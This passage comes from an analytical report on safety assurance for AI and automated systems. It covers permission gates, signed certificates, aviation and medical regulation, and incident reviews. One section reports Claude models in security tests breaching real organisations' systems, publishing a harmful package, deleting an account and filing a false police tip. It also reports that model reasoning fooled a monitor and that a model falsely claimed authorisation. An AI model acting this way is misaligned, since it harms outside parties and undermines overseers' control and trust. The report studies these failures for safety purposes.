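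A count of patients is a weak reason to move to the next phase. Even 250 renewals without an objection would put an upper limit of 1.2% on the objection rate, and 250 patients spread over 192 drugs is little more than one per drug. Medical Economics reports a stricter version that requires 250 reviewed decisions in each class of drug. That would support a separate upper limit for each class, though at the published rate of disagreement the limit would be nearly 13%.

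The pilot has error evidence, a list of permitted drugs, monthly reporting and a graded action, but its evidence about the individual patient is incomplete. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether renewals should depend on access to the health record that the patient's usual provider keeps. Under the rule for missing evidence, if a renewal requires a recent kidney test and the agent can't find one, the renewal should go to a physician. The agent's reasons for recommending the renewal wouldn't replace the missing test.

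### Permission settings for software agents

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code let users sort actions into "allow", "ask" and "deny". A user might allow the agent to run tests, make it ask before it publishes code, and deny it access to a file of passwords. A "deny" rule overrides any other rule that matches the same action.

These settings account for the harm an action could do but for none of the other evidence. The agent gets the same permission in an unfamiliar project as in a familiar one, and keeps it after repeated mistakes unless the user changes the rule. "Ask" also relies on a person's judgement, which was an unreliable safeguard in the approval experiments by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues.

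In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) propose software that chooses its action based on confidence. It would combine evidence such as the clarity of the request, the quality and freshness of the data, and the model's calibration, then proceed, proceed with a warning, retry, fall back, escalate or terminate. This is close to the X-ray hospital's ladder, but they leave the rules for combining the evidence to a later document and report no performance tests.

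Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, built and tested a more specific gate. A server turns each request from the user into a short-lived certificate, which lists the permitted kinds of action, their limits and the server's confidence that it understood the request. If the user asks for a new entry of 23.50, the certificate covers that entry, and the server rejects an attempt to record 2,350. The main routing rules are:

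| Finding | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Standing permissions forbid the action | Deny |
| Low confidence | Ask the user to clarify |
| Medium confidence | Prepare a draft or preview for review |
| High-risk action | Preview the effects and require confirmation |
| High confidence and low risk | Carry out the action within its limits |

Low confidence can only reduce the agent's authority, and so can everything else in the certificate. The reason is simple set theory:

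permitted tools = tools in the standing permissions ∩ tools in the certificate

An intersection contains only what is in both sets, so the agent could never use a tool that the organisation had forbidden, even if the confidence scores were random. But if the server gives a high score to a wrong interpretation of a request, the agent may do something that the organisation allows but the user didn't want.

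In the largest comparison without a language model, which used 176 synthetic tasks, certificates reduced the share of tasks with an unnecessary high-risk tool visible or an action beyond the request from 100% to zero. They reduced the authority available to the agent but not the harm done, since the system without certificates had not completed any unsafe action on those tasks either. When the server had certificates, about 14% of the legitimate tasks ended in a question to the user.

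In 306 trials with real language models, the agents again completed no unsafe action. But the server accepted a draft that went beyond the user's request in 9% to 27% of the tasks that should have triggered a restriction, depending on the test. A draft does no harm until someone approves it, but people approved many unsafe requests in the earlier experiments. Zhu and Wang wrote the tasks and the correct certificates themselves, and they caution that observing no failures doesn't mean there is no risk. Their check of the confidence rules used 12 invented cases and tested only whether the software followed the table, not whether high confidence predicted a correct reading of the request.

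### Attested preconditions and signed certificates

An agent's confidence is still partly its own account of itself. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes relying on independent parties instead, as a pharmacy relies on a licensing body. An agent that wants to prescribe a controlled drug would go through these steps:

1. It declares the action to a central hub, which returns a unique identifier and a list of facts to establish.
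2. It asks separate services to confirm the patient's record, the absence of a dangerous drug interaction and a valid licence. Each service signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The hub checks the signatures, the identifier and the expiry times. If an answer is missing or out of date, it refuses.
4. A fixed rule decides whether the confirmed facts permit the action, and the hub records the decision in a log that reveals any later alteration.

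The hub doesn't examine the agent's reasoning. This approach suits facts that an outside service can look up, and it would have helped with the missing laboratory results in Utah. It doesn't establish that the drug is right for the patient, so it can supplement an error bound but can't replace one. Salfeld-Nebgen also acknowledges that a signature shows who confirmed a fact but doesn't prove the fact is true, and that circumstances can change before the confirmation expires. The paper includes a working prototype and examples from prescribing and software release, but no measured error rates.

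*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) applies a similar idea to approving a whole system. An assessor would score the system from 0 to 100 on each of risk, alignment with its intended goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. Every score must reach its threshold, so a high score for human control can't make up for a low one for auditability. Where safety is at stake, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also reach the threshold.

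Before any scoring, software checks that all the required evidence is present. If any is missing, the software refuses approval or sends the case to a person, depending on the policy. An approved system receives a signed certificate that states its permitted use, conditions and expiry date. The issuer can revoke the certificate after an incident or a change in the model. A hospital's software could check the certificate each morning before switching the system on.

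Saparning's paper is a specification, and its scoring needs more work before anyone could use it. It defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, but its rule requires a high score for approval. As written, the rule would pass more dangerous systems more easily, so implementers would have to reverse the scale. They would also have to show that systems with higher scores on the reversed scale cause less harm in use, because a valid signature doesn't show that the score was well chosen.

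## Incident reports on systems that acted on a wrong reading of their situation

Every graded-action rule depends on the system's reading of its situation. If the X-ray hospital's software misidentified an untested scanner as a familiar one, the rule would let it send out the report. Investigators have reconstructed several real incidents in enough detail to show how a system read its situation, what it did next and what might have stopped it.

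### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

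| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Stationary, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; the car plans to steer round it |
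| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends and an alarm sounds |

The sensors detected the woman in time, and the software reported no faults. But whenever the software changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was walking across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian because it wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

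Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The software was supposed to check the hazard during that second while the human operator had a chance to take over, but it didn't warn her that the delay had begun. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software was designed to sound an alarm and slow the car gradually. The operator had been looking down towards her phone. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

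The delay probably did less harm than the earlier misreadings. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, so braking at once within that limit would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. If the software had recognised the danger 2.5 seconds before impact, when it instead judged that a bicycle was in the next lane, the car would have had about 48 metres in which to stop and needed about 42.

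The applicability check was missing. Uber had restricted testing by speed, road type and weather, but not by whether people might cross mid-block. This resembles the unlisted parameter that Kaakai and colleagues warn about in aviation, except that here the software produced a usable sign of trouble. The object's classification kept changing, which meant the software had not reliably identified it, and a gate could have slowed the car for that reason alone.

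The fallback was also weak because it relied on a person who received no warning. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision. Uber's cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times, but they did so with operators on board, so that record is weak evidence of how the software performs when the operator isn't watching.

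The car had a second safeguard, Volvo's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. Like the simple controller in a Simplex design, Volvo's system could have acted without relying on the software that had misread the situation.

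A better explanation would probably not have saved her. A display that read "bicycle in the next lane" would have accurately reported the software's conclusion and reassured anyone who looked at it. An early alarm might have made the operator look up. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed and to brake hard even when braking could only soften a collision. It also made Volvo's emergency braking available while its own software was driving.

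### The Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the car had correctly detected and tracked the woman before hitting her. The software then classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of staying where it was.

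Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car moved at 7.7 mph with the woman underneath it and failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view until the car stopped, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not classify or track her.

Cruise did have a graded-action rule. According to its recall filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the car would either pull over or stay put after a collision, depending on who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. Pulling over is often sensible, but here the system applied the rule to a false description of the collision and chose the action specified for that description.

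A fallback action is only as good as the system's reading of the situation when it selects that action. Adding more fallback actions would not have helped the Cruise car, because the software would have chosen among them using the same faulty reading. A better rule would have taken account of what the software didn't know. It had been tracking a pedestrian in front of the car, the car had hit something, and the software had lost track of her. Under the rule for missing evidence, the car should have stayed put until someone established where she was. The published report, quoted by IoT World Today, concluded that an attentive human driver "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation".

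The software could have given "side impact, pulling over" as a faithful explanation, but nobody could have checked and corrected it in the few seconds before the car moved.

Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise initially told some regulators that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, without saying that it had then dragged her. Cruise acknowledges that California suspended its driverless permits partly for failing to disclose this.

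### Claude models in security exercises

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during tests. Its fuller assessment in September added a fourth incident. In each exercise, a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target's computer. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally block this kind of work, as it usually does for such tests.

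| Model | What it wrote about its situation | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it had reached was simulated | Published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security firm's database |
| Internal research model | The internet was a complete replica | Entered an outside organisation's system, then stopped when it recognised a real company |
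| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was real but part of the exercise | Downloaded a company's user data and deleted an account |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The machines belonged to the exercise | Entered an outside party's system and read one person's private information |

Anthropic's July report suggested that the models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the simulation. Anthropic withdrew that account in its September assessment, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

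The experiments behind this change test unusually directly whether written reasoning explains an action. Researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions.

The researchers then replayed the moment before the model committed to publishing the package. With stronger signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet made it abandon the original route every time, and in 22% of those replays it still looked for a simulated alternative.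 The belief in a simulation therefore had some influence, but it explained the model's behaviour much less well than its reasoning implied.

That reasoning could also have misled an automated check. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 record with the reasoning included, it flagged about 1% of the actions, because the model's claims about a simulation led it to classify them as harmless. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. In the research model's case, the written reasoning helped detection, since the monitor would probably have missed the harm if the model had not written about it. A reasonable design would use written reasoning to raise alarms but never to cancel them.

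Several parts of a certification-grade output were missing. The evidence that the models' actions were harmless was the instruction that no internet was available, and nothing checked during the runs whether this was still true. The models were also working outside tested conditions, because Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its limits.

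A working way to stop was also missing. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its exercise impossible, recognised this and tried to end the task, but another configuration error made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times before the session ended. When researchers replayed the research model's exercise with a working way to quit without penalty, the model quit every time within four turns of losing its original target. Anthropic has since added monitors that halt a test if a model unexpectedly reaches the internet.

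### A deleted account and a fluent admission

Opus 4.7 had spent most of its session on the fictional target when it found a real company with almost the same name. It wrote that the website and its users were real, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because of the name and because it could reach the website from the exercise network. Among other things, it then deleted a user's account from the live system.

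Anthropic's researchers replayed the record up to various points and questioned the model. When they asked whether it was authorised to use the system, it answered yes in 75% of its replies. When they asked who had given that authority and whether it covered a real company's live system, it always acknowledged that its actions were not permitted. In one reply it listed the actions it should not have taken, including a command that had probably deleted a real user's record, and said it should have stopped as soon as it realised it had reached a live system.

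This explanation of the error is clear and appears to be correct, but no control had required the model to answer those questions before deleting the account. In replays without the questions, the model questioned ownership or authority in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time. A good explanation after an action is therefore not evidence that a control was in place before it.

Asking the model for an explanation in time might have helped, but only if someone had pressed it further, because its first answer was usually wrong. Independent confirmation, as Salfeld-Nebgen proposes, would have been safer, since nobody could have confirmed permission that the company never gave. When researchers added a notice from the company's system that access was not permitted, the model engaged with that system in about 23% of replays, down from about 69%, and almost all of the remaining engagement was reading.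 A firm instruction from the operator reduced the share to zero.

Other models' accounts of themselves were less dependable. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its replies to an ordinary question, but in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note. An incident review that relies on the system's own account may therefore reach a different conclusion if someone words the question differently.

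### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), this led the model to fill in a police form about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia on 18 July. It claimed to recall someone who matched the description of the killer, though the website contained no such description.

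The model had treated a real form as material for an exercise. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's admission that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A list of prohibitions permits any action its writers forgot to include. Listing the permitted actions instead, as in the certificates that Zhu and Wang tested, would have blocked the submission unless someone had deliberately allowed it.

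A plain explanation could have changed the outcome more easily here than in the other cases. If the software had paused and shown a person the words "submit an invented tip to the police", that person would probably have refused. The pause would have mattered as much as the words, because nobody reads along during a test that runs across many random webpages. The tip was stopped at the receiving end, where it was marked as spam.

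Monitoring was slow as well. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the submission. The police called the delay unacceptable. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* describes another case, in which a Claude model obtained aggregate vote counts that normally cost a fee. The model did not access or change any voter registration records.

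### Sources, rates and hindsight

Companies supplied much of this evidence about themselves. The NTSB is independent, but it relied on Uber for the record of the driving software's conclusions. Investigators could check Uber's data on the car's movements against data from Volvo's equipment, and the two matched. Cruise chose and hired both Exponent and Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that reviewed its dealings with regulators. Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients also included General Motors, and that the firm's report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

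Anthropic is the only source for the experiments on its own models. It has published the Mythos 5 record and signed an agreement for METR, an outside evaluation group, to investigate all four incidents. The police have confirmed that they received the false tip.

These cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because people rarely report similar misreadings that did no harm. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed one of the four incidents. It eventually searched about 481 million records and found only those four, which involved seven runs. Dividing seven by 481 million would not give a meaningful failure rate, because most of the runs it searched probably had no chance to reach an outside system.

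Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, in a separate test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 36%). AISI, which published its own report first, had deliberately allowed internet access. The rate comes from one exercise with the usual safeguards switched off, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use.

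Recreating an incident can provide more runs but introduces other problems. In Anthropic's simulated version of the security exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and the newer Claude Opus 5 in 31%. The automated tester was actively trying to provoke such behaviour, and a model that concluded it was in a simulation had read its situation correctly.

Hindsight also makes it seem more obvious than it was that Uber's software should have slowed the car when the classification kept changing. The NTSB report doesn't give how often classifications changed on trips that ended safely. If they changed every few minutes, a car that slowed each time might have been unusable, or other drivers might have hit it from behind. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in automated mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car.

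## Rules in sectors that approve safety-critical products

Makers of chemicals, aircraft and medical devices often need a regulator's approval in advance, whereas Uber needed none to test its driving software on Arizona's roads in 2018. Regulators of these three product types have begun to set out the evidence they expect when a product relies on a model. Laws and regulations bind the companies they cover, while guidance describes evidence that an agency expects to accept, so a company may propose something else. Drafts can still change, and an industry standard becomes binding only when a regulator or a contract adopts it.

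### Models that predict toxicity

A company that wants to sell a chemical may have to show whether it poisons fish. Instead of a laboratory test, regulators sometimes accept a prediction from a (quantitative) structure-activity relationship, or (Q)SAR, a model that estimates a property of a substance from its molecular structure. In November 2004 the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on what should accompany such a model. The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* list five items:

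1. a defined endpoint, meaning the exact property that the model predicts
2. an unambiguous algorithm
3. a defined domain of applicability
4. measures of how well the model fits its own data, how robust it is and how well it predicts other substances
5. "a mechanistic interpretation, if possible"

The fifth item is a kind of explanation. For example, if a model predicts higher toxicity for substances that dissolve easily in fat, the interpretation might be that they pass easily into a fish's cells. The notes to the principles say that an interpretation isn't always scientifically possible, that one model may have several, and that a model without one may still be useful to regulators. The aim is to ensure that someone has considered a possible mechanism and documented it.

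Knowing the mechanism can still help with the third item, by helping to define the boundary of the model's domain. The notes say that a model may be reliable only for certain structures, physical properties and mechanisms of action. Suppose that every chemical in a model's training data harms fish by disrupting their cell membranes. The model will probably underestimate the toxicity of a pesticide that attacks the nervous system, even if its molecules resemble those in the training data. Output statistics for chemicals inside the domain couldn't reveal this limit.

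The OECD's reason for the second item is that outsiders can't independently establish how well the model performs without the algorithm, though the item looks like a demand for explanation too.

Regulators then learned that a valid model can still produce an unacceptable prediction. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) therefore adds a check of each prediction. An assessor asks whether the user entered the correct input, whether the substance lies within the model's domain, whether the prediction is reliable, and whether the result suits its intended purpose. The assessor can rate the uncertainty of each element as low, medium or high and give more weight to the critical ones. The acceptable level of uncertainty depends on the use. For example, it may be lower for a prediction that replaces a test than for one that helps decide which of 500 chemicals to test first.

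These are the same two decisions as in the X-ray example: approving a system and deciding whether to accept an individual output. The framework has a separate mark for undocumented evidence, so that missing documentation isn't mistaken for a good result. But a person makes the final judgement, and "medium uncertainty" doesn't put a bound on the error rate. Nineteen years after the fourth principle asked for "appropriate measures" of a model's ability to predict new substances, the OECD experts found no scientific consensus on how to measure it, and they left the question out.

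Unlike the OECD guidance, the European Union's chemicals law, REACH, is binding. Section 1.3 of its Annex XI allows a (Q)SAR result to replace a test if the model is scientifically valid, the substance falls within the model's applicability domain, the result is adequate for the purpose, and the company documents the method. The section doesn't list a mechanistic interpretation as a condition.

### Four levels of authority in aviation

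The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, has gone furthest in writing down what it expects from AI. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four levels according to the relationship between the system and its user. Earlier guidance divides three of them further:

| Level | What the AI does | Role of the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | None |
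| 1A, 1B | Improves what the user perceives (1A) or helps the user decide (1B) | Makes every decision |
| 2A, 2B | Acts automatically, on tasks set in advance (2A) or as a partner with a shared goal (2B) | Oversees the system |
| 3A | Acts independently | Can override it when needed |
| 3B | Acts independently | No user |

By analogy, an X-ray reader that issues reports by itself would belong at level 3. The same paper states a rule for AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. This comes close to stating the trust decision as a regulatory principle, because more evidence is required when no human has checked the output.

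EASA's most detailed text is Issue 2 of its Concept Paper (March 2024), which covers levels 1 and 2. It isn't binding, but EASA can refer to it when agreeing requirements for a particular project.

### Learning assurance comes first

Engineers who certify conventional flight software can trace each piece of code to a written requirement, but nobody can do this for the parameters of a neural network. EASA's substitute is learning assurance, in which the developer provides evidence about the data, the training process and the finished model. Under Objective LM-04, the developer should provide quantifiable bounds on how well the model generalises, which correspond to the error evidence in the X-ray record.

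Objectives DM-08 and LM-16 deal with gaps in that evidence. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), developers must show that their data represent the operating domain and that they have verified the model across all of it. One method EASA suggests is to divide the domain into boxes and check whether each contains enough data and whether the model behaves stably there. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so the method is practical only when there are few parameters.

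*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that testing alone can't meet EASA's objectives, because no finite set of tests can certify correct behaviour across a very large input space. It gives this as a reason for formal verification, in which a program proves that a network has a stated property. But a regulator who accepts a 1% error rate doesn't need the model to be right on every input, and tests on a random sample can provide evidence that the model meets that limit. The box method is useful because the average error rate could be low even if the model often fails in one part of the domain that was hardly tested, such as landing into low sun.

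EASA puts explanation after learning assurance, which has to establish confidence in the system's performance and intended behaviour. EASA says that "without this confidence, AI explainability is impractical."

### What EASA files under explainability

The 19 objectives with the prefix EXP, for explainability, cover much more than reasons for an output:

| Objectives | What the developer should provide |
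|---|---|
| EXP-01 to EXP-03 | A list of the people other than users who need explanations, what they need them for, and suitable methods |
| EXP-04, EXP-07 | An indication of confidence in each output, and a check that it stays at the specified level |
| EXP-05 | A check that inputs stay within the operating domain, in both range and distribution |
| EXP-06 | A check that outputs stay within performance limits |
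| EXP-08, EXP-09 | Records of the monitoring, and of data that can explain the system's behaviour afterwards |
| EXP-10 to EXP-17 | Explanations for users that are clear, relevant, timely and valid |
| EXP-18, EXP-19 | Procedures for responding to the monitoring, and warnings of unsafe conditions |

EXP-04 to EXP-07 are about confidence, applicability and monitoring, so a company could truthfully say that it had met several of EASA's explainability objectives without giving a reason for any output. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), an industry group's white paper on certification, separates these subjects more, listing probabilistic assessment and explainability as two of seven main challenges.

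If an airline wants to use an approved system at another airport, EASA doesn't require the developer to identify again who needs explanations and why (EXP-01 and EXP-02). But the objectives on confidence, monitoring and recording (EXP-04 to EXP-09) apply again, as do DM-08 and LM-16, so the evidence about where the system works must cover the new airport.

EASA sees no need for special explanations for users at level 1A, because they work much as before. From level 1B to level 3A, users need enough information to make decisions, work with the system or override it. At level 3B, the system acts entirely alone, and explanations aren't needed during operation only because there are no users. This isn't evidence that explanations contribute nothing to safety. Engineers, authorities and accident investigators still need them for development and investigation at every level from 1 to 3.

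According to the paper, a system that can lower the landing gear should tell the crew before it does so, because the action changes how the aircraft flies. EASA sees no benefit in explaining an action to the user in real time when the situation is time-critical. The Cruise robotaxi was in such a situation.

The experiments on reliance suggest that two of the objectives for users are weak. Under EXP-17, the developer should ensure that the explanation is valid. This is the hardest part, yet EASA suggests no way of doing it, although it does suggest ways of meeting EXP-11 to EXP-16. The methods it mentions for EXP-03, which include heat maps and local approximations, are only illustrative. Under EXP-13, the level of detail should take account of how much the user trusts the system, and EASA notes that a trusting user may accept less detail. But pilots who trust the system too much are the most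 likely to miss its mistakes, and giving them less information could make this worse.

### From guidance to rules

EASA published its first proposed AI regulations, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA's summary describes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the EU AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports EASA as saying that organisations would have to define an operating domain, set measurable performance indicators and detect deviations in service. The proposal would initially limit how critical an AI system's function may be. It would also prohibit safety-related systems from learning during operation, so developers would have to release each update through a controlled process.

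None of this is binding yet. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. According to the terms of reference for this work, EASA intends to amend rules on aircrew, air traffic controllers, aerodromes and drone airspace, among others.

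EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds level 3, where the user may be elsewhere or absent altogether. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog post about the opening chapters, describes two replacements for a user who watches continuously. Under remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system sends an alert. Under delegated oversight, a separate system monitors in place of a person.

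Remote oversight fails when the detector classifies an unfamiliar input as familiar, as even good detectors often do, because the remote operator is never alerted. Delegated oversight resembles the Simplex design, but it would offer similar protection only if engineers could verify the overseer and the overseer assessed the situation independently. An overseer that relied on the Cruise car's software for its description of the collision would have approved the decision to pull over.

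According to the same blog post, EASA calls the operating domain a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer who can't trace an output to a requirement can at least say that the system produced it within the conditions the developer declared. In effect, an applicability statement replaces part of what an explanation of the code used to provide. It can't replace all of it, because a system can be wrong even about a familiar input.

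According to the same post, a system that makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would judge each case. Giving credit for lives saved is reasonable in principle, but someone has to estimate the benefit before the system has much of a record. The post mentions "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real data without acting, and these seem the best source of evidence for that estimate.

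Guillaume Soudain, who later wrote Issue 2, said of an earlier concept paper that full oversight of the design phase was mandatory at every level. Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* also quotes him as saying that level 3B would require "extremely powerful safety and security analyses". He did not mention explanations to users among these requirements.

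### The joint industry standard

Regulators usually leave engineering detail to industry standards. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing one for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. According to their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only models trained on labelled examples and then frozen. It excludes human factors, and therefore explanations for pilots. Its approach to safety is based on performance, and the presentation describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

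The first issue of the standard also covers nothing more critical than development assurance level C. Aviation engineers assign these levels from A, for functions whose failure would be catastrophic, to E, for functions whose failure would not affect safety. Level C normally corresponds to a "major" failure, such as one that significantly increases the crew's workload. The camera system that Cima and colleagues studied would probably exceed this limit, because they classed an unannounced failure as hazardous, which normally calls for level B.

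The limit makes the statistics much more manageable. Rules for large aircraft allow a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours at most. By the 3/n rule, 300,000 hours without a failure would support that rate at 95% confidence. One hundred airliners flying 3,000 hours each could collect those hours in a year. For a hazardous failure, the maximum is about one in ten million hours, and the same fleet would need a century. (An assurance level describes the rigour of development and isn't itself a failure rate, so the calculation applies to the aircraft function that uses the model.)

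Progress has been slow. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee at the time aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page still lists the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. A separate report on human factors has the same target date.

### The FAA and Britain's military regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It is a plan for developing assurance methods and sets no objectives for manufacturers to meet. It proposes gaining experience with lower-risk uses before moving to more critical ones, and relying on industry standards where possible. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes in use. It warns against describing AI as if it were a person, since responsibility belongs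 to the people who design and operate it.

In a notice about aircraft software, Britain's military aviation regulator similarly recommends that early machine-learning models remain fixed and operate within a defined domain (MAA, 2025).

### Pilots and black boxes

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants more than this. It told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers. It also considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions.

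If "understand" means following how the parameters produce an output, this rule would exclude almost every neural network, whatever its record. EASA is more permissive, acknowledging that even full learning assurance may not make a complex model's inner design transparent and relying on other evidence to compensate. If "understand" means knowing what the system was tested for, how it performs and what it did before an accident, the two positions are much closer.

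The association's most concrete worry is that a system may reach the edge of its operating domain and invent an answer without alerting the crew. An explanation is a poor defence against this serious danger, because a system that invents an answer could also invent a reason. EXP-05 and EXP-19 address it directly by calling for a domain check and a timely warning.

Pilots also have a professional interest in keeping their authority, but that doesn't make their argument wrong. Experiments on reliance support their claim that a nominal human check isn't enough, and EASA agrees that simply placing a human "in the loop" does not suffice.

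### Medical software that explains and medical software that acts

US medical law makes an unusually clear distinction between software that explains a recommendation to a doctor and software that acts on its own. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The explanation reduces the evidence that a developer must supply, but only because a person makes the decision.

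The exemption depends on Congress's assumption that a doctor who can review the basis for a recommendation will not depend on it. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, however, clinicians often followed biased models even when heat maps showed the flaw. The exemption would not have covered those models, because it excludes software that analyses medical images, but doctors may respond to other software in the same way.

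The diabetic eye-screening system IDx-DR needed device authorisation, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then wrote a binding rule for products of that type, 21 CFR 886.1100. Developers must provide clinical evidence of sensitivity, specificity and predictive values under the expected conditions of use, with a confidence interval for each measure. They must justify treating several samples from one patient as independent, and test how results vary between users and cameras. The rule does not require the software to explain an individual result, even though the patient may receive that result before anyone has looked at the image.

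A product's performance can change when its maker updates the model. Section 515C of the same Act, which Congress added in 2022, allows the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that a plan for an AI device include the planned modifications, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects.

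The maker of the hypothetical X-ray reader could use such a plan to add films from two new scanners. The FDA would judge the proposed test before the results were known. The maker might commit to retraining the model, testing it on at least 600 new automatic reports from each scanner, and releasing the update only if the upper limit on the miss rate is below 1% for both. If the update fails, the old version stays in use and continues to defer films from those scanners.

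In January 2025 the FDA published two further drafts, one of which covers AI-enabled devices throughout their life. It recommends providing evidence about the training and test data, results for relevant groups of patients, and a plan for monitoring performance after release. It treats explanation mainly as one possible way to make a device transparent to its users, along with clear information about its purpose and limits.

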